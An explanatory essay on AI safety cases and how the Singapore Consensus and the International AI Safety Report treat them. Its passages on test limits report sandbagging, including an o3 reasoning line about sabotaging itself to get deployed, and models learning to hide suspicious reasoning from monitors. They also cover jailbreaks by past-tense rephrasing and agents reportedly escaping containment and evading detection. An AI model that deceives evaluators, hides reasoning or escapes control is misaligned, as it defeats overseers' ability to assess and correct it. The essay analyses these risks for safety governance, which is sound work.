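# Safety cases in the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report: where they appear and how these agendas are received

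## What a safety case is and what the two documents are for

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms in the United Kingdom write safety cases to satisfy themselves, and then a regulator, that they control their risks. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply the method to general-purpose AI, meaning models and agents that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

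Two international documents discuss safety cases. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, with editions in 2025 and 2026, lists problems that safety researchers should work on. The International AI Safety Report, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. Whether either document supports using safety cases to decide on releases depends on what a safety case involves and what each document is meant to do.

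### The parts of a safety case

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use a guide, *Safety cases*, that calls for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is a statement about the system. An argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records.

ONR gives the sample claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier against the release of fission products (radioactive atoms left by the nuclear reaction) in normal operation and in anticipated faults. A much simplified case for that top claim might run as follows.

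| | Normal operation | Anticipated faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim | The fuel stays intact while the reactor runs within its limits | The fuel stays intact if a foreseeable fault occurs, such as the failure of a coolant pump |
| Evidence | Calculated fuel temperatures; experiments that confirm the computer code; operating records for the same fuel | A systematic list of faults; tests on fuel samples at fault temperatures |
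| Argument | The highest calculated temperature, plus a margin for error, lies below the point at which the fuel's casing fails | Every fault on the list leads to milder conditions than the samples survived |
| Assumptions | Operators keep the power below a set limit | The list omits no significant fault; the shutdown system acts in time |

The layout gives a reviewer specific points to challenge. If someone finds a fault that the list omits, the right-hand sub-claim is no longer supported, even if every test result is still valid. Assumptions also become instructions for the plant's operators. ONR lists operating limits, training and maintenance requirements as outputs of a safety case, so the power limit in the table would become a control room rule.

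A test report on the same fuel would record the temperatures the samples survived, and a checklist would record that the manufacturer had followed the relevant standard. Neither would include an argument from those facts to the conclusion that the reactor is safe enough to run. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treat this argument about an outcome as the defining feature of a safety case. They also place the burden of proof on the developer, since the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

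### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases grew largely out of accidents. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed their use in six UK industries. A fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which introduced site licences and the duty to produce a safety case. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to a public inquiry under Lord Cullen and then to a similar duty offshore. Railways followed in 1994, after a fire at King's Cross underground station and an accident at Clapham, as privatisation was breaking up the network.

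Regulators were also moving from prescriptive rules, under which an operator shows that it has met detailed technical requirements, to goal-based ones. Under goal-based rules, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses the means that suit its plant and has to argue that they achieve the goal. The usual British goal is a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle dates from a 1949 court case involving the National Coal Board, and it requires an operator to reduce a risk unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

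Writers on AI often cite aviation as a precedent for safety cases, but it is a mixed one. Providers of air traffic services use safety cases to obtain approval, but Sujan and colleagues point out that the certification of civil aircraft does not require one, and civil aircraft have extremely low accident rates. British military aircraft do need safety cases, and the review that followed the loss of a Nimrod was severely critical of how the responsible parties had written and assessed the aircraft's case. These industries all adopted the method because setting out the reasoning seemed better than leaving it implicit, not because trials had shown that it worked.

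Lord Cullen wrote in 1990 that a safety case should primarily assure the operator itself, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Nuclear regulators are still trying to restore that priority. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) replaced two older guides with one, aiming to make safety cases once again practical documents that operators use to run their sites safely.

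### The first versions for AI

Two papers from 2024 describe what a safety case for advanced AI might look like, and both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite them. One is by Buhl and colleagues. The other, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, examines how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

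Their procedure has six steps. The developer first describes the setting and everything it wants to deploy, including the models, supporting software and human staff. Second, it replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to exclude, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Fourth, it divides the whole into smaller subsystems. It then argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an excluded outcome alone, and finally that subsystems acting together are unlikely to cause one.

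Clymer and colleagues proposed four types of argument for a safety case. An inability argument holds that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with no restrictions on it. A red team, a group of testers who play the adversary, works out how a user or the system itself might cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those plans could pass. The argument is supported if the system still fails after the developer trains it on these tasks to draw out any hidden ability.

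To complete the argument, the developer must also show that the training would have drawn out the ability if it were there, that the system will not acquire it during deployment, and that the red team can match the people who might misuse the system. This last claim is hard to justify because someone may build software around the model that the red team never thought of.

A safeguard argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, is that measures around the system, such as monitoring, keep the risk below a threshold even if the system could do the harm. To set a strict standard, testers assume that some users and some models are pursuing their best available plan for causing a catastrophe, and must show that the plan still fails.

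In a trustworthiness argument, the developer again grants the capability but claims that the system will behave as intended. Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to use. Users may collectively put more effort than the testers into finding ways round a model's rules, and testing may miss rare inputs that trigger disastrous behaviour. A model may even behave well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances. In a deference argument, their remaining type, developers would rely on AI advisers to vouch for other AI systems, after showing that the advisers were trustworthy and at least as reliable as human judges.

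They expected developers to rely on these types in roughly that order as AI grew more capable, and three developers have already lost the option of an inability argument for biological weapons risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out misuse to help create such weapons.

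Buhl and colleagues were more concerned with governance. In their scheme, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company challenges it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. They divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Their example is a model with one trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The scope includes a margin for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer has to write a new case once the system exceeds that margin.

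They also distinguish a safety case, which concerns one system, from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks across all its models. Showing that a company followed its framework is not enough for a safety case. The case must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why it sets a capability threshold where it does.

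Neither paper settles how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets the limit at one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a one-year deployment, these figures differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are only illustrations, but the same evidence could meet the looser limit and fall far short of the stricter one. A decision-maker who accepts a safety case therefore also accepts the risk threshold it uses.

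These papers introduced the idea to AI, and later work has gone well beyond them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers have since drafted templates for particular arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a wider classification that includes capability, comparative, risk-based and causal arguments, with a separate type for adherence to recognised standards.

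In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI safety cases leave out most of a system's life. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until decommissioning. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is one step among many. Much of the AI literature focuses instead on the finished model just before release. The criticism applies well to Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately concentrate on deployment decisions, but less well to Buhl and colleagues, who note that some industries start a case before development and keep updating it. It also weakens any argument for AI safety cases that relies on the record of nuclear power or offshore oil, where operators have to maintain a case throughout the system's life.

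### Who writes the two documents, and what they may say

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) introduced the first full edition as the work of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Shorter Key Updates followed in October and November 2025.

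The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a writing team of more than 30 and a narrower subject, the "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a consolidated draft. Governments nominate reviewers, but the writers decide which comments to adopt and have full discretion over the content.

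Both editions of the International AI Safety Report state that they make no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition adds that the advisory panel gave technical feedback only and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. The common phrase "the Report's recommendations" is therefore a mistake. The Report describes how people use a practice such as the safety case and what evidence bears on it, but leaves governments to decide whether to require it.

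The forewords may add to the confusion because some are by ministers, who do advocate policies. In the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, calls for action on gaps in risk management alongside innovation. That call is his own and not a recommendation of the Report.

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) recommends research. It sets out the results of a conference on 26 April 2025 that drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight scientists prepared a consultation draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing research agendas. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the final text is meant to contain points of broad agreement. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied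 two of the five writing coordinators. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed as individuals, so their contributions do not commit their employers.

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical safety research and excludes research on AI policy, though it notes that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. The 2026 edition, which followed a second meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, keeps the same limit, although a companion report on AI agents also covers current risk management practice. Within this scope, the Consensus can call for research that would strengthen safety cases, but a call for governments to require them would fall outside it.

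The two documents share contributors, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent documents would. Bengio chairs the Report and sat on the Singapore planning committee. Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the first Report, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, were both writing coordinators in Singapore. Tegmark and colleagues also build openly on the Report, which they describe as backed by 33 governments. That figure probably counts the 30 countries and three international organisations that nominated panel members. Their backing does not extend to the text, since the first edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any supporting government.

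## What the International AI Safety Report says about safety cases

The International AI Safety Report describes safety cases as one of many methods for managing risk, and a fairly new one for AI. It defines the term and notes that some companies refer to safety cases. It gives far more space to two problems that any safety case would have to overcome: evidence about AI risks arrives slowly, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

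### The passages on safety cases

Bengio and colleagues explained in October 2025 that AI changes too quickly for a yearly publication, so shorter Key Updates appear between full editions. That November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers and governments were doing about risk.

In the part on institutions, Bengio and colleagues group safety cases with incident analyses and performance logs as assurance methods, which developers use to support claims about their products. They describe a safety case as a set of claims about acceptable behaviour, with evidence that a model or system will stay within those bounds. They trace the idea to aviation and nuclear engineering and cite eight works. They also note that few developers had adopted safety cases and that experts still disagreed about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

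The evidence in this passage is thin. Bengio and colleagues state that developers use safety cases "or equivalent analysis" to justify their safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, but all three references are to material from AI companies. To show that adoption is inconsistent, they cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme. Most combine measurements with expert judgement, but few publish their full methods or check systematically whether the controls they document match real-world outcomes. These findings concern risk assessment in general and do not show how many organisations use safety cases, but they are relevant because a reviewer cannot challenge a safety case if the developer keeps the methods behind it private.

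Three months later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adopted the usual definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is acceptably safe in its setting. This is stricter than the Key Update's definition. A chatbot might stay within its bounds by never naming a dangerous pathogen and still help someone grow one. Under the 2026 definition, the developer has to argue that the bounds themselves are good enough.

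The definition appears in a table of 14 methods for analysing and evaluating risk. The methods are listed alphabetically, not by importance, and according to the caption, some will not suit every developer. The entry on safety cases cites three research works and one company framework, Google DeepMind's.

In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that developers or regulators can use a safety case as the basis for important decisions, such as whether to deploy a system. They do not say there how often anyone has made a decision that way.

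Safety cases also come up in the section on loss of control, which covers scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues list several lines of research on managing models that may not behave as intended, including the development of safety cases that aim to show, with high confidence, that a model is unlikely to subvert the measures meant to control it. These would be safeguard arguments in the terms used earlier. The report calls the surrounding field nascent and cites a single work for this use of safety cases.

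The International AI Safety Report also mentions safety cases when it describes companies' safety frameworks. These commonly require a capability evaluation before the developer adds safeguards, and "a residual risk analysis or a safety case" afterwards. Because a safety case is one of two options, companies' current practices may not depend on it.

### How safety cases relate to other practices

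The International AI Safety Report divides risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. It places safety cases under analysis and evaluation, though a full safety case would draw on work from all four parts. The table shows how seven common risk management practices relate to a safety case.

| Practice | What it involves | Relation to a safety case |
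|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Mapping how a harm could come about | Could feed one, by listing the outcomes to exclude |
| Capability evaluations | Testing whether a model can do dangerous tasks | Could feed one, as evidence for an inability argument |
| Red-teaming | Searching for flaws by playing the adversary | Feeds one where a framework calls for it after safeguards are in place |
| Risk thresholds | Setting limits that trigger action | Could feed one, by giving "acceptably safe" a definite meaning |
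| Layered safeguards | Combining defences so that one can stop what another misses | Could feed one, as evidence for a safeguard argument |
| Incident reporting | Recording failures and misuse | Could feed one, by testing its assumptions after release |
| Safety frameworks | Committing in advance to tests and responses | May call for one, but can accept a residual risk analysis instead |

A developer can carry out all seven steps without writing a safety case. Safety frameworks come closest to requiring one, but a company can satisfy that step with a residual risk analysis, an estimate of the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Such an estimate need not set out claims and arguments for a reviewer to challenge.

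Bengio and colleagues write that some researchers pursue interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to make more convincing arguments that a model is safe. Safety cases have the same purpose. The report adds that these methods were not in common use and were not known to work as well as other ways of evaluating models. Other researchers try to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition. Their proofs assume that the model is tested under the same conditions in which it will be used, and the technique does not yet work on large models.

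Layered safeguards show why good practice alone does not amount to a safety case. If a developer installs three filters that each stop 90% of harmful requests, one harmful request in 1,000 gets through when the filters fail independently, but one in ten gets through when the same requests get past all three. A list of the filters would not show which is true, so a safety case has to include evidence that they fail independently. The Key Update describes research in which several layers together were vulnerable to attacks designed to break each one.

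Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate into a large total even when each looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by more than 60%, yet each model could pass a safety case that compared it only with its predecessor. A safety case with a fixed limit on total risk would catch the problem, but someone would first have to set that limit.

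### The twelve safety frameworks

The Report's best-known figure on company practice is that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues instead count all companies with a framework, and report that there were at least 12 by November and that the number had more than doubled during the year. The same 12 companies appear in both publications. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

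Much of these frameworks consists of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the developer will take a stated measure, such as tighter security. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously. They differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and what responses they promise. Some commit a developer only to pausing work on a model, while others include deleting its weights.

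Bengio and colleagues conclude that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them, because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. The frameworks do not fully match international risk management standards, and they put less emphasis on some prominent harms, including unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. According to one study described in the Key Update, they did best on commitments to mark AI-generated content and worst on those to secure model weights.

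In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues find that many AI frameworks do not connect a capability to its likely effect in the world. This is the most serious gap for a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues say must make that connection. The frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. An outsider therefore has to infer how much risk a company accepts from how it responds to a capability, such as by restricting access or delaying a release. So the 12 frameworks do not show that the companies have argued that their models are safe.

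The same passage includes a warning that even leading firms with formal frameworks often lack systems for connecting incidents after release to their safety documents. Such a company could leave a safety case unchanged after events had disproved one of its assumptions. Feakins and colleagues made a related complaint about AI safety cases that cover only the finished model just before release.

### Tests before release and behaviour in use

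Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests often overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. For safety, the greater worry is that tests will miss a danger. The gap weakens each main type of argument in a different way.

An inability argument holds only if a model fails tests because it lacks the ability being tested. Results vary with the wording of the prompt and the choice of test questions, so it is hard to show with high confidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. A model's ability can also rise after testing, since many systems perform better with more computing power to work through an answer.

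Models can also underperform on capability tests, which is known as sandbagging. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one, OpenAI's o3 model was given questions about dangerous capabilities and told that doing well might lead developers to remove those capabilities. In its written reasoning, the model suggested that this might be an alignment test and then wrote, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" This is an example of evaluation awareness, which Bengio and colleagues treat as part of a wider "situational awareness". They report that it had become more common since the previous edition. By contrast, the fuel samples in a reactor's safety case react to heat in the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring them.

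A safeguard argument depends on how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds of testing affect what it finds. Sometimes the flaw is simple. For example, researchers have got past safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

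How effective a defence appears depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. For models released up to mid-2025, sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A developer could then describe the same defence as stopping 93% of attempts or as failing half the time against attackers with ten tries, and an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about 97% of the time. A safety case that cites a success rate therefore has to state how many attempts it allows for and explain why real attackers would make no more.

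The gap most directly weakens trustworthiness arguments, because their main evidence is good conduct in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

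Attempts to correct a model's bad behaviour can also weaken the evidence that it is trustworthy. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which developers can monitor for signs of deception. If developers use what they find to train the model, it may learn to hide suspicious reasoning while still producing the unwanted output. A trustworthiness argument that relies on the absence of such signs therefore also depends on the claim that training did not teach the model to hide them.

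Some of the evidence that tests cannot provide comes from actual use. Bengio and colleagues describe field-testing, monitoring after release, and staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups. A developer could write a narrow safety case for the first group and extend it as results come in. This staged approach does not work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies if later evidence shows a problem.

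### The evidence dilemma and the burden of proof

Governments face the same problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work or cause harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They present their whole assessment as an aid to policymakers facing this dilemma.

Regulating AI early is risky because the technology can change. Some governments tied their rules to the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models run, which may make those thresholds less effective. Waiting is also risky, because major laws usually take years to pass, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

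The UN's scientific panel on AI later described the same dilemma, saying in July that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel, so this is not independent confirmation.

Events in 2026 showed how quickly an assessment can become outdated. The 2026 edition, published in February, covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems did not consistently show the abilities needed to undermine human control in actual use, though researchers had seen rudimentary forms of those abilities in laboratory settings. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio described agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade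 detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. A government that read the report in February and waited for real incidents would have seen them within eight months, but only after the agents had acted.

A requirement for a safety case would respond to the dilemma by changing what happens while the evidence is unclear.

| Evidence before release | If the authority must show danger | If the developer must show safety |
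|---|---|---|
| Shows that the system is dangerous | No release | No release |
| Unclear | Release | No release, or release only within limits the developer can justify |
| Shows that the system is acceptably safe | Release | Release |

The two rules differ only in the middle row. That row matters most for the risks in the 2026 edition, which concentrates on emerging risks because scientists understand them least. When the authority carries the burden of proof, developers can release systems whose risks are poorly understood. A safety case requirement shifts the burden to the developer, so the government can act without waiting for proof of harm.

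The requirement would also make developers gather the evidence, which they are best placed to do. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how a model did in internal tests, while outsiders often do not. A shared requirement could ease commercial pressure too. At present, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. If every company needed a convincing safety case before release, a rival could not gain that advantage by skipping the work.

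In 2025, the three developers that could no longer rule out that their models would help with biological weapons took a step in this direction by adding safeguards. They treated doubt as a reason to act, which is how a burden of proof on the developer is supposed to work. But they also released the models and judged for themselves whether the safeguards were sufficient. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

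Moving the burden of proof does not create the missing knowledge, however. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists could not yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid specific harmful behaviours. If a regulator required such assurances, advanced models might all fail, and people would lose benefits in fields such as medicine and scientific research. If it accepted weaker arguments, the outcome would depend on how well reviewers could judge them. Regulators would therefore still have to weigh the harm of acting too early when deciding how strict the standard should be.

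Where to place the burden of proof depends on whether a society considers it worse to block a safe system or to release a dangerous one. Evidence can show how likely each mistake is, but not how to weigh them. The International AI Safety Report excludes policy recommendations from its scope and notes that acceptable levels of risk may differ between regions. It could not demand that developers prove their systems safe without going outside that scope, even if the facts in the 2026 edition supported the demand. Bengio can call for action when he speaks for himself, as he did at the Security Council.

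Readers sometimes overlook this distinction. IISD, a research institute that works on sustainable development, wrote that the 2026 edition "recommends layering multiple approaches". The executive summary states only that layering offers more robust risk management, without recommending it.

In one place, though, Bengio and colleagues come close to making a recommendation of their own. They write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including through extra tests that allow for bad actors removing the safeguards. They do not say there that developers must also argue that the results make the release acceptably safe, or that anyone else must review that argument.

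## How governments, researchers and the press received the two documents

Most public reactions to the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus have praised the cooperation behind them. Fewer have assessed their content, partly because so many of the people qualified to do so helped write or review the documents. Hardly any responses to either document discuss safety cases, so a government's support for the documents is not a position on safety cases.

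### Who backed the Report

In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that 33 governments backed the International AI Safety Report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the number at 29 national governments. Only one government left in between, although the two counts differ by four.

| Who nominated a member of the Report's advisory panel | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
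|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations (EU, OECD, UN) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 32 |
| Figure in that year's Singapore Consensus | 33 | 29 |

The 2025 figure includes the three organisations, unlike the 2026 figure. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) more accurately described the 33 as "countries and intergovernmental organizations".

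The United States left the International AI Safety Report's panel after the first edition. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce sat on the panel for that edition, but the second edition lists no American nominee. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content or been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it did that January when it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

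The American position shifted soon after the first edition came out. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The United States still differed from other governments in September 2026, when *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position from President Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

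In *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, the newsletter writer equitablefutures objected that the country refusing to back the Report is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The refusal matters to anyone who hopes governments will act on the evidence, because the US government has more power over these companies than any other. It had much less effect on the text, which no government had to approve. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT still helped write the 2026 edition, and all five companies or their AI laboratories reviewed it. The first edition's reviewers included the Chinese developer Zhipu but not OpenAI. Zhipu is missing from the 2026 list, although China again nominated a panel member.

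### Praise for the cooperation

The governments that commissioned or hosted the documents have been their warmest supporters. The UK commissioned the Report. In their joint foreword to Bengio's 2025 edition, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, called it a "landmark report" and a testament to global cooperation, while acknowledging that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the launch release from the Report's Office of the Chair, included a statement by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who valued the new edition as a scientific basis for decisions.

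Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose foreword also appears in the 2026 edition, came closer to judging the content. He picked out model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and if-then commitments as practical approaches, and described the world's risk management frameworks as immature. He did not mention safety cases, though a developer could use all three approaches in one. He also linked AI safety in India and the Global South to fair access to computing power and data.

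Singapore has promoted the Consensus mainly as a tool for coordination. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presents the 2025 edition as a shared research roadmap and a common language, especially for the ten countries it lists as members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). At a UN panel, the minister Josephine Teo asked governments to treat scientific input as a foundation for lasting policy, not a constraint on it (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*).

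Max Tegmark, who helped to plan the 2025 conference, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He credited Singapore's government with showing that there was agreement. This is a participant's view, but the 2026 edition's list of contributors gives it some support. The list includes staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and officials from the UK, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Neither edition lists a US federal agency among its contributors' affiliations. Euronews overstated the diplomatic weight of the 2025 meeting by reporting that "leaders from 11 countries" had attended, when the participants contributed as individuals.

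The Singapore Consensus's focus on research made agreement easier. Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Rival companies and countries can agree to study how to test a model without agreeing on what to do if it fails. They would have to agree on that before they could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model.

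Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped to write both editions of the Report, has examined how it was produced in more detail than the ministers did. He calls the Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but he argues that summarising research differs from forming a scientific consensus. His model for consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its authors through a broad call, working groups argue until they reach reasoned agreement, and outsiders review several drafts. When the authors cannot agree, they use fixed terms that each stand for a range of likelihood, and they attach comments from dissenters.

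Bommasani also points out that the Report's sources need not be peer-reviewed. The Report chooses them for their originality, their impact and how openly they describe their methods and limitations. That policy suits a field in which research goes out of date quickly, but it also let the Key Update rely on companies' own material about safety cases.

Although the 2025 Singapore Consensus had appeared months earlier, Bommasani does not consider it among the existing routes to consensus. The Singapore meetings involved several rounds of comments, but the 2026 conclusion describes disagreements only in general terms, so a reader cannot tell which priorities nearly everyone supported and which divided participants. The conclusion also acknowledges that the text was drafted in English, that contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use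 generative AI.

### What the press reported

Journalists mostly summarised the documents. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* reports that the 2025 Consensus deliberately leaves out political questions. It also reports the call for methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as bow-tie analysis, which maps the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other and the barriers in between. Nuclear operators use such analyses in their safety cases, but the article does not mention safety cases. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports the number of contributors to the 2026 edition and Teo's remarks on trust.

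Some coverage of the 2026 Report was firmer than the official release, which said that many safeguards were improving but risk management remained "fallible". In Germany, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* called existing safety practices "insufficient". Both heise online and IISD wrote that the Report "calls for" stronger infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content, which again presents description as advice. The legal blog Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and the state-owned China Daily were more careful, noting that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. China Daily also quoted Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, who thought policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation better, whatever their views on policy.

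The Decoder, heise online and IISD do not mention safety cases, and neither do the ministers in their forewords or the IMDA officials in their article. One likely reason is where the term appears. The 2026 Consensus leaves it out of the executive summary and the list of research priorities by policy area, the parts that busy officials and reporters are most likely to read. The 2026 Report defines it in a table of 14 methods and in the glossary.

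Most debate about safety cases has taken place in other publications. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues published their proposals before the first full edition of either document, and safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues have criticised the method in their own literature.

### Too many priorities, or the wrong ones

The 2025 Singapore Consensus listed a great deal of research but ranked little of it, a complaint that the second edition partly addresses. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues name three concerns that recent events have made critical: growing misuse, open-weight models that approach the best closed ones, and AI that can undermine oversight. They also sort the most urgent work into seven policy areas, but concede that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research.

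For biological and chemical security, for example, the agendas call for studies of uplift (how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task), practical risk thresholds, filters for training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They don't rank these items, so a funder who can afford only one gets no help in choosing. Contributors can agree to a list as long as they accept that each item is worth doing, but a ranking would require some of them to accept that their own field comes last.

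Critics also disagree about which harms deserve attention, and the two documents have changed their scope in different ways. The first edition of the Report covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on emerging risks, and they say other assessments cover them, including the work of the UN's scientific panel. That panel's first report, which Xinhua described in July 2026, addresses human rights, child safety and the environment. The Singapore Consensus added whole areas on child safety and mental health, because sexual deepfakes and suicides involving chatbots had become serious problems within the year.

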